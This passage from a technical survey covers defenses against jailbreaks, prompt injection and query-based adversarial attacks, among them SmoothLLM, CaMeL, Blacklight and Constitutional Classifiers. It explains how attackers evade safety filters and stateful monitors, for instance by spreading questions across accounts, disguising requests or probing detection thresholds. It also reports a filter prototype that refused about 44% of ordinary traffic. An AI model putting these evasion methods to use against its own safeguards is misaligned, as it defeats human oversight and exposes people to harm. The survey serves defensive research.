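Researchers have tried to restore such a limit for text. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from one kind of jailbreak, in which an automated search finds a string of characters to append to a harmful request. Changing a tenth of the string's characters at random could bring the attack success rate below 1%. Their defense adapts the noisy vote:

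1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the language model, and let a judge decide which answers are harmful.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

The paper also gives a certificate, which assumes that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the appended string change. Take a prompt of 240 characters that ends with a 100-character attack string. Let the defense change 24 characters in each copy, and let k be 8. At least eight of the changes then fall within the string in about 86% of copies. With this share as α and N copies, the chance that the vote stops the attack is

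sum, for t from N/2 to N, of (number of ways to choose t copies out of N) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

With ten copies, this comes to 99.9%. But the proof for images holds for any network and any attack within the radius, while this proof assumes the attack is fragile. An attacker who knows about the defense would look for one that isn't fragile. If only 40% of altered copies stopped a prompt from working, the vote of ten would stop it 37% of the time.

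Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but never to zero. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 is

attack success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives about 4% after six changes and never drops below 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, in which an altered copy still works with a probability of at most ε. In the example above, an ε of 5% lowers the certified figure only from 99.9% to 99.6%.

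That result depends on ε being the same for every attack string, but the curve is an average over many strings. If the last 1.3% comes from a few strings that survive almost any change, voting won't stop them, and an attacker can search for more. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defense's random changes.

Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM resisted an adapted version of the automated search. Attacks that reword the whole request are harder to stop this way because they contain no fragile string. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that random character changes give only moderate protection against these attacks and make the model worse at ordinary tasks. It proposes changes that preserve a prompt's meaning instead. These damage ordinary prompts less, but they may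 leave a persuasive rewording intact.

### Deleting words and checking again

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a firmer guarantee. A safety filter checks the prompt and every version made by deleting up to a set number of tokens, the words or word fragments a language model reads. If the filter finds any version harmful, it blocks the prompt.

Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request, and an attacker appends 20 tokens to disguise it. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter is certain to block the prompt, however the attacker chose the tokens. The perturbation limit is the number of added tokens, and unlike SmoothLLM's certificate, the proof requires no assumption about how fragile the attack is.

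The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker can add them only at the end, allowing up to 20 deletions requires 21 checks, including one of the full prompt. If the attacker can add them anywhere, allowing up to three deletions from a 100-token prompt requires 166,751. This number grows with prompt length, which Robey and colleagues considered impractical for most jailbreaks.

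More checks also mean more false alarms, because the filter blocks a harmless prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, 21 independent checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure should be lower because the versions are nearly identical, so the filter will tend to make the same errors on them.

The guarantee shows only that adding a few tokens can't hide a request that the filter already recognizes. It doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form. It also doesn't cover requests that an attacker has reworded, translated or spread over several messages, because these are not a known text with tokens added. Human jailbreakers put most of their effort into changes like these.

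### Training on attacks inside the model

Latent adversarial training follows Mądry and colleagues' method more closely. Words are discrete, but a language model turns them into activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. A trainer can change these numbers slightly, as an attacker changes pixels. The inner loop uses gradients to find a small change to the activations that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The outer loop then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change.

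This brings back the gradients and the perturbation limit, but the limit now applies to activations, which an outside attacker can't set directly. Nobody knows which prompts keep the change in activations within the limit. A reworded request may move them much further than any change used in training. Many small changes in activations may also not correspond to any possible prompt, so the model may use capacity defending against attacks that nobody could carry out. Even perfect robustness within the limit therefore wouldn't guarantee anything about a given set of prompts.

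The evidence for such methods has to come from attacking them. Rando and colleagues argue that latent adversarial training, random preprocessing, external filters and training on known jailbreaks all fail to produce a system whose security can be quantified in a well-defined way, and that the first evaluations of some of these defenses overestimated their robustness. Schwinn and colleagues also describe language model defenses that seemed robust until simple changes to the attack broke them. Latent adversarial training may still make jailbreaks harder to find, but its progress can't be measured as Mądry and colleagues measured theirs, against a limit that attackers also had to respect.

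### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Defenders can also assume that an attacker will fool the model, and design the system to limit the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It introduced CaMeL, which protects agents (language models that can use tools such as email or a calendar) against prompt injection.

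Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the accountant named in their notes, and someone has hidden instructions in those notes. In an ordinary agent, one model reads both the request and the notes, and may follow either. CaMeL separates the work:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the accountant's address, send the invoice there.
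2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and returns the address as a piece of data.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before every action, the interpreter checks these records against security policies, and refuses the action or asks the user if a policy forbids it.

Hidden instructions in the notes can't add a step such as deleting files, because the model that writes the program never reads them. They can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the accountant's. The policies are meant to catch this. For example, one might require the user's approval before a private document goes to an address from an untrusted source.

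This guarantee does not depend on a perturbation limit. Injected text of any length or wording can completely mislead the quarantined model and still not get around a correctly written policy. The designer must fix the set of permitted actions in advance, but that set is much easier to write down than a list of all the texts that might mislead a model.

CaMeL makes an agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks involving email, banking and travel, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its guarantee in force, while an undefended system solved 84%. Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted content are particularly difficult. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start granting them without looking.

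CaMeL doesn't ensure that the content itself is accurate. If the agent's task is to summarize a web page, text on that page can still distort the summary, because this involves no forbidden action.

The same gap explains why the design works better against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the system can trust the user's request and distrust everything else, and the harm usually comes from an action that software can block. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the request, so the privileged model would write its program for the attacker. The harm is often in the answer, which reaches the attacker without any further tool call. To stop it, a system would have to recognize harmful text, so it would again depend on the safety filter.

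A closer counterpart for jailbreaks is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. No prompt can draw out what the model doesn't know and can't work out. Rando and colleagues describe research with this motivation. The defenses it proposes have to withstand attackers who retrain the model as well as those who prompt it, and attacks that combine the two have already broken many of them.

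## Limiting, disturbing and watching an attacker's queries

A query attack works by comparing a classifier's answers to slightly different inputs. An operator can interfere with this comparison without changing the classifier, for example by returning less precise answers, adding noise to the inputs, or watching for the pattern that an attack leaves in the stream of queries. The adversarial examples still exist, so the value of such a defense depends on how much harder it makes them to find.

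### Less precise answers

Suppose a small probe raises the target label's score from 0.1312 to 0.1319. A service that rounds scores to two decimals returns 0.13 both times, so the attacker can't see the increase. A larger probe might raise the score to 0.1352, which rounds to 0.14. Rounding therefore forces the attacker to use larger probes, which give less exact measurements, but it doesn't stop the attack.

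The service could also withhold scores completely, but label-only attacks would still work. Changing or hiding the scores therefore can't force an attacker to make more queries than the best label-only attack needs.

Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual content that returns only a level from 1 to 5. They counted levels 4 and 5 as flagged and used RayS, a label-only attack that raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount and flips the direction of these changes one rectangle at a time. The attack worked, but the median change after 79 flagged queries was 32/255, which is large enough to notice. Against laboratory models, the same attack had reached 8/255. The researchers mainly blamed the input format, because the service accepts only ordinary image files, which can't store the small differences that RayS normally measures.

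### Noise in the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed adding a little random noise to every image before classifying it. They reported that this neutralized most query attacks and barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed when it works. Attacks such as AutoZOOM estimate a slope by comparing an image x with a copy shifted slightly along a random pattern u. With the defense, this estimate becomes

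slope ≈ [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ

where f is the loss, μ is the size of the attacker's probe and ν is the strength of the defender's noise. The service draws new noise for each query, so v₁ and v₂ differ and don't cancel out.

Suppose the true slope of f along a pattern is 2, and the defender's noise can shift each answer by up to 0.02 in either direction. A probe of size 0.001 raises f by 0.002, so the measured difference lies anywhere between −0.038 and 0.042, and its sign is close to random. A probe of size 0.05 raises f by 0.1, so the measured difference lies between 0.06 and 0.14, and the attacker always gets the direction right.

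The defense therefore depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe. When Qin and colleagues set both to 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10, and they concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well small noise defends a model. But an attacker who uses a larger probe measures the slope less accurately. On ImageNet, increasing the probe from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

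An attacker can also repeat each measurement and average the results. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so 100 repeats make it a tenth as large. The table shows NES on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.02, probes of 0.001 and a query cap that rose in proportion to the repeats.

| Repeats per measurement | Failed attacks | Average queries when successful |
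|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 1,448 |
| 5 | 36.1% | 4,078 |
| 10 | 34.2% | 5,763 |

Four times as many queries reduced failures by only 14 percentage points. Qin and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the attack's error that stays above zero however often the attacker repeats a measurement. But the actual error could be lower than the bound, so the bound doesn't prove that averaging must fail.

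The table also uses a probe one-twentieth the size of the noise, which favors the defender. In another test, on a different CIFAR-10 network, the researchers tuned both the probe size and the number of repeats. NES then failed on only 5% of images, compared with 1% without the defense. Square Attack failed on 11.6% and the bandit attack on 47.8%. The noise lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 96.6% to 93.6%.

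Noise more effectively protected an adversarially trained network, which tolerates stronger noise. It raised Square Attack's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89.5% to 87.4%.

Randomness has another drawback in a safety filter, because an attacker may need the filter to fail only once. If a noisy filter blocks a particular input 95% of the time, someone who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. The operator has to notice the repeated submissions to prevent this.

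### Remembering past queries

Spotting an attack from the pattern of many queries is called stateful detection. It relies on the fact that most query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first such detector for adversarial examples:

1. Convert each image a user sends into a list of 256 numbers and store it in that user's history. A neural network called a similarity encoder makes the conversion, and its training teaches it to give similar-looking pictures similar lists.
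2. For each new image, find the 50 most similar entries in the history and average their distances from it.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, cancel the account and clear its history.

The threshold was set so that a random stream of CIFAR-10 training images would raise a false alarm on 0.1% of queries. The encoder matters because a slight rotation changes many of an image's pixel values but hardly changes how it looks.

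The attacker loses an account with each detection, so the researchers counted detections per adversarial example. The label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries. This is the highest rate the design allows, because each new account can send 50 images before it has enough history for a comparison.

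The researchers then tried to evade their own detector by altering every image before sending it, so that it no longer resembled earlier ones but kept its label. In their best version, a trained network made these alterations. This attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. Against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, it triggered only 12. Neither detector can stop a transferred example, because the attacker sends it only once.

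Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, argued that banning accounts doesn't stop an attacker who can easily open more. In their tests, the 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of an attack's queries, and attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight instead keeps one store for all users and rejects suspicious queries without banning anyone. Its comparison has to be fast, so it uses short fingerprints:

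1. Round each pixel value to coarse steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, which removes most small changes.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it. Convert the contents of each window into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents. A secret value in the calculation prevents attackers from predicting the hashes.
3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
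4. Reject the image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one stored fingerprint.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. Changing one value affects at most 20 of them, which on average replaces about a third of one hash in the fingerprint. To avoid a match, an attacker has to change values all over the image by enough that rounding doesn't remove the changes.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image collections. Blacklight usually detected an attack within 2 to 7 queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. Adding noise to the queries didn't help the attacker, because noise strong enough to hide an attack also made it fail. Blacklight clears its store once a day, but an attacker who paused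 after each rejection until the next reset would have needed about three years to attack one image.

### Using rejections as feedback

An attacker can infer from a rejection that two images were too similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this to measure the detector's threshold, much as HopSkipJumpAttack measures a decision boundary. Their method, which adapts existing attacks, first sends copies of an image with different amounts of noise and uses binary search to find the smallest amount that the detector accepts. The attack then makes its probes and steps at least that large, and draws a new probe or step whenever the service rejects a query.

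The table shows success rates against Blacklight on 100 images from each collection, with a perturbation limit of 0.05. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Feedback used | Original attack | Adapted, CIFAR-10 | Adapted, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 99% (1,540 queries) | 100% (10,551 queries) |
| Square Attack | Scores | 0% | 93% (218 queries) | 84% (173 queries) |
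| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | 0% | 82% (1,615 queries) | 50% (27,620 queries) |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 0% | 98% (3,302 queries) | 38% (4,262 queries) |

At commercial prices, evading the detector added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example. Random rotations, shifts and zooms, which Li and colleagues had used to test Blacklight, succeeded at most 33% of the time on the same images. Unlike Feng's attacks, these changes did not adapt to the detector's responses.

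Making the detector stricter helped little. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the trade-off between detection and false alarms by deriving upper bounds on how often such detectors can catch an attack.

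Feng and colleagues also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them, which would hide the detector's decisions. But an attacker could then get a wrong label for an unchanged image by submitting it twice.

Newer attacks beat the 2019 detector without disguising any queries, because they needed so few that an attacker could switch accounts after each ban. Square Attack took an average of 67 queries and two accounts, and HopSkipJumpAttack took 21 accounts. The Boundary Attack had needed 288 accounts in 2019, partly because the detector was strong and partly because the attack was inefficient.

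*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents a label-only attack that evades Blacklight by adding noise to its search direction. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that also uses how the classifier's scores change over a series of queries. Feng's method still produces adversarial examples against this detector, but only with heavy noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similarly large changes. This claim remains untested, because Feng's method predates the detector and was not built to disguise a pattern in the scores.

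### Flagged queries and cheap ones

An attacker can lose accounts when their queries are flagged, so Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several label-only attacks to raise fewer flags, even if this took more queries overall.

These attacks repeatedly measure how far the decision boundary lies in some direction. Binary search does this with few queries, but about half of them land on the forbidden side. An attacker can instead start on the permitted side and move toward the boundary in small steps, stopping at the first flag. For a line divided into 10,000 intervals, the options are roughly:

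| Search | Queries | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 14 | 7 |
| One interval at a time from the permitted side | Up to 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 coarse steps, then 100 fine ones | Up to 200 | 2 |

The problem resembles the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, with only a few eggs to use. The method doesn't help with queries that only test which side of the boundary a single point is on, such as HopSkipJumpAttack's direction probes.

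Across the tests, the redesigned attacks triggered between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags. On ImageNet, RayS went from 244 flags to 103 while making 3.4 times as many unflagged queries, a trade that would benefit almost any attacker. HopSkipJumpAttack went from 953 flags to about 610, but its unflagged queries rose from about 800 to an estimated 1.1 million. That trade makes sense only if avoiding one flag is worth more than about 3,300 extra unflagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that one flag is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged queries, so the redesigned HopSkipJumpAttack may or may not be worthwhile.

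The total number of queries an attack makes can be misleading when a platform restricts accounts based on flagged queries. Against the commercial detector, the original RayS attack needed fewer queries than the redesigned one (225 compared with 311), but more of them were flagged (172 compared with 79). If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook does, the original attack uses up 25 accounts and the redesigned one uses up 12.

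An attacker can send fewer flagged queries by sending many more unflagged ones, but this is harder when the operator looks for similar queries as well as counting flags. Thousands of small steps along one line produce nearly identical images, which a detector like Blacklight should catch easily.

### Bans and monitoring for language models

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a service can return these probabilities or withhold them. They help an attacker in the same way as a classifier's scores. If a new wording makes a compliant answer slightly more likely, the probabilities show it even when the model still refuses. Without them, the attacker has only the answer and whether the safety filter blocked it.

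Hiding a filter's scores stops most earlier automated attacks, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. But in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), AISI reported that an automated attack using only yes-or-no feedback found universal jailbreaks against filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI developed the attack on accounts exempt from bans, and noted that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could complete the attack.

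AISI doubts that better filters alone will solve the problem if they are applied to each interaction separately. It advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic and to use several layers of defense, so that an attacker can't succeed by optimizing against just one layer.

Combining a filter's decisions across an account's requests helps distinguish attackers from ordinary customers. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary requests and correctly flags 80% of an attacker's requests. If the company reviews every account that reaches five flags, it will review the attacker after six or seven requests on average. If errors are independent, only about one in 5,800 ordinary accounts will reach five flags within 1,000 requests. But errors are probably not independent, because a toxicologist or security researcher may ask questions every day that resemble misuse.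 Such customers would reach five flags much more often.

If the attacker instead abandons each account after its first flag, the same 1,000 requests take about 800 accounts, and no account reaches the limit. If the service also has a million ordinary customers who each send 1,000 requests, about 303,000 of them will have exactly one flag by chance, so the number of flags per account no longer separates the attacker from everyone else.

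The company can still check when the flags occur. Only one ordinary account in 2,000 has its first request flagged, so hundreds of new accounts with immediate flags would stand out. To match the ordinary rate, an attacker would have to add about 2,000 harmless requests per flag, or 1.6 million in all. Opening accounts may also take money or effort, particularly if each one needs its own phone number or payment card, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed.

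Blacklight compares queries from all users, so an attacker can't evade it just by using multiple accounts. Its fingerprints can also work on text. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight reduced the success rate of a word-substitution attack on a classifier of film reviews from 100% to 0%. When they adapted the attack to evade Blacklight, a preliminary version succeeded 78% of the time, changing 20% of the words on average. Similarity is also a less reliable warning sign in text than in images, because legitimate users can send thousands of similar prompts, for example when a company uses one template to summarize all its customer emails.

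Some misuse involves prompts that don't resemble each other. In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that these attacks evaded detectors that judge one prompt at a time, while methods that track a user's requests over time showed promise.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the attacker spreads the questions over identities that the service can't connect. It compares practical defenses with an ideal one that makes the best use of everything the service can observe, including the meaning and metadata of past requests. All the practical defenses did worse, and even the ideal one can't detect an attacker combining the answers outside the service. Linking the histories of different accounts might reveal the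 attack, but if the accounts belong to unrelated people, their harmless requests can look like parts of an attack and get blocked.

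## Detecting attacks on images and filtering prompts and answers

Stateful detection compares several queries, so it can't catch an attacker who sends a single finished adversarial image. Catching that attacker requires a detector that judges each input by itself. Around 2017, after many attempts to classify adversarial images correctly had failed, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead, which seemed easier. Safety filters for language models also judge one exchange at a time, but they look for harmful content rather than the signs of tampering that image detectors look for.

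### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They first tested each detector against an attacker who didn't know it existed. If that attack failed, they tested the detector against an attacker who had its weights.

Some of the detectors were second neural networks that had learned to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones. To fool both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with one additional class, "adversarial", whose raw output is

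(detector's output + 1) × highest output among the ordinary classes

The detector's output is positive when it flags an image. Suppose the highest ordinary output is 8, for "dog". If the detector's output is 0.5, the additional class gets (1 + 0.5) × 8 = 12 and wins. If the attacker lowers the detector's output to −0.25, the additional class gets (1 − 0.25) × 8 = 6, and the label is "dog". An ordinary white-box attack can make the merged classifier label a cat as "dog", and an attack that does so has therefore also evaded the detector.

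| Detector | Images | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional "adversarial" class | Digits | 98.5% detected | Always succeeds, with changes 10% larger |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Evades it, with changes 34% larger |
| Blurring | Digits | 80% neutralized | Succeeds with no larger changes |
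| Random switching-off of parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | 98% success, with changes about five times larger |

On CIFAR-10, even the largest of these changes were too small to see. An attacker without the weights did almost as well against the defense that adds a class. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of that defense on different images, and 98% of the examples they made using the copy also fooled the original.

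The random detector classifies each image 30 times, with different parts of the network switched off, and flags it if the answers vary too much. The merged classifier failed against this detector, which still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that many fixed copies of the network all mislabeled, and this worked. They called this the only detector of the ten they had not completely broken. It would have looked much stronger than it was if they had stopped after their first adaptive attack.

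Several detectors relied on differences that had little to do with adversarial examples in general. One looked for patterns of variation that ordinary images barely contain. It worked on digit images because the pixels near the border are almost always black, and attacks had changed them. An attacker could avoid those patterns, and on CIFAR-10 the difference did not exist. Another detector flagged images whose activations in the network's last hidden layer were unlike those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples were more typical by this measure than the photographs they were made from.

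### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. He treated a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at a given distance if it labels the original image correctly and, for every change within that distance, either returns the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at a given distance can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half that distance.

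Take a detector that is robust up to 8/255, and a photograph of a cat that an attacker has changed by up to 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the attacked image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 of the attacked one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the original photograph is one and lies within the search radius of 4/255. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. Within that distance of the original, the detector never accepts an image under a wrong label, so the answer is still "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

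Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search about 10²⁹³¹ images if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to four brightness levels in either direction. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cited evidence that robust classifiers were limited more by a shortage of data than of computation. He concluded that a claim about a detector at 8/255 should surprise us as much as the same claim about a classifier at 4/255. His conclusion is a judgment, not part of the proof, and it would no longer be persuasive if someone found a way to turn enormous amounts of search into robustness.

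Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One paper reported 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, but the best classifier at that size reached only 30%. Another paper reported good results on digits for changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

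Certified results fit the rule closely. The certified classifier that Tramèr examined had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The option to reject inputs thus seems to let a defense withstand changes about twice as large with similar accuracy. Readers can check a surprising claim about a detector by halving the distance and comparing the detector's robust accuracy with that of the best classifier at the halved distance. If the detector's accuracy is much higher, either it implies an unrecognized breakthrough in classification or its designers tested it with too weak an attack.

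### From tampering to harmful content

Tramèr's proof works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The number of changed words is one such measure, so the theorem formally covers text. But it is useful only where small changes don't alter the correct label, and changing a single word can make a harmless request harmful. A safety filter also has no label to recover after it rejects a prompt or answer, because rejection is already the correct output for harmful content. Its task is full classification from the start, and the theorem doesn't change how hard that is.

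Filters for language models have an advantage over detectors of image attacks because they look for something the attacker needs. An attacker can remove the traces of tampering from an image and still fool the classifier, but someone who wants dangerous instructions needs an answer that contains them. They can disguise the request and the answer, though a disguise that confuses the filter may also confuse the model. However, a filter has to separate harmful content from harmless content on the same subject, which is a less clearly defined task than spotting changed pixels.

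The defender also benefits from seeing the model's answer. A filter that misses a disguised prompt can still catch the attack in the answer, which the attacker can influence only through the model.

Being able to refuse when unsure helps less than one might expect. Image detectors can also refuse, and Tramèr's definition counts rejecting an ordinary image as an error. The operator of a safety filter can lean toward blocking, since attackers seldom gain from getting harmless requests blocked, but ordinary customers will then have more of their harmless requests refused. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, a filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate blocks about 1,000 harmless requests to stop at most 10 harmful ones.

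### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's researchers built their filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons around a written list of rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the procedure:

1. Write a "constitution" that names permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is not.
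2. Have a language model without safety training write requests of every kind, along with answers to them.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks.
4. Add harmless material, so that the filters also learn what to let through.
5. Train one language model on this data to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data.

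The answer filter works while the model is still writing. After each token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Because nobody can take back a stop, the training gradually shifts from the current estimate to the highest one so far:

prediction = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

Here ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the prediction after the third token is 0.2 early in training and 0.7 at the end.

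The paper reports on two generations of filters, and its best-known results come from different generations. People attacked only the first, a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants to a red-teaming program, in which people try to break a system so that its owner can fix it, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One jailbreak had seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product.

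The practical version used smaller models and a constitution for chemical weapons only. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With rules for all four kinds of weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74%. In automated tests with jailbreaks held out of training, the chemical-weapons version blocked 95%, while the model's own safety training blocked 14%. Nobody in the bounty program had tried to break this version.

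### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text, or get the model to word its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. These disguises also made the model less accurate. When the researchers applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

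The new filter reads the prompt, then checks the answer in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it took 50% more computation than the older pair of filters. To reduce this, the researchers had a smaller filter screen everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The smaller filter can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

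The final version replaces the smaller filter with a linear probe. For each token, the probe multiplies the guarded model's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results, and a high total indicates harmful content. During training, the researchers averaged these totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. They also made the tokens with the highest totals count most. Otherwise, training would have penalized the probe for giving low totals to the harmless opening of a conversation that later turned harmful.

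A probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the final version, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then decides by

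score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × filter's score

Combining the probe with the filter caught more jailbreaks than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate filters, so one could more often make up for the other's mistakes.

For each design, the researchers ran a bounty program with eight test questions. They counted a serious failure whenever an attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

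| Design | Attack queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

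Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final version and 0.073% for the older design as they rebuilt it. By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the larger improvement was in computation. The researchers also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but those two figures describe different systems, rules and traffic.

### What thirteen failures against two can show

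The older design failed at about twice the rate of the single joint filter, but both rates are based on very few failures. If the two designs were equally secure, the joint filter would have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time by chance alone. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the older design's failure rate to the joint filter's runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the data are compatible with a joint filter that fails at anywhere from twice the older design's rate to a nineteenth of it.

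Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious failure, an attack that took 30 hours to discover. If the final version were no better than the older design, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce so large a difference from the older design slightly less than 5% of the time. The combined result is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, but it doesn't show which newer design is best.

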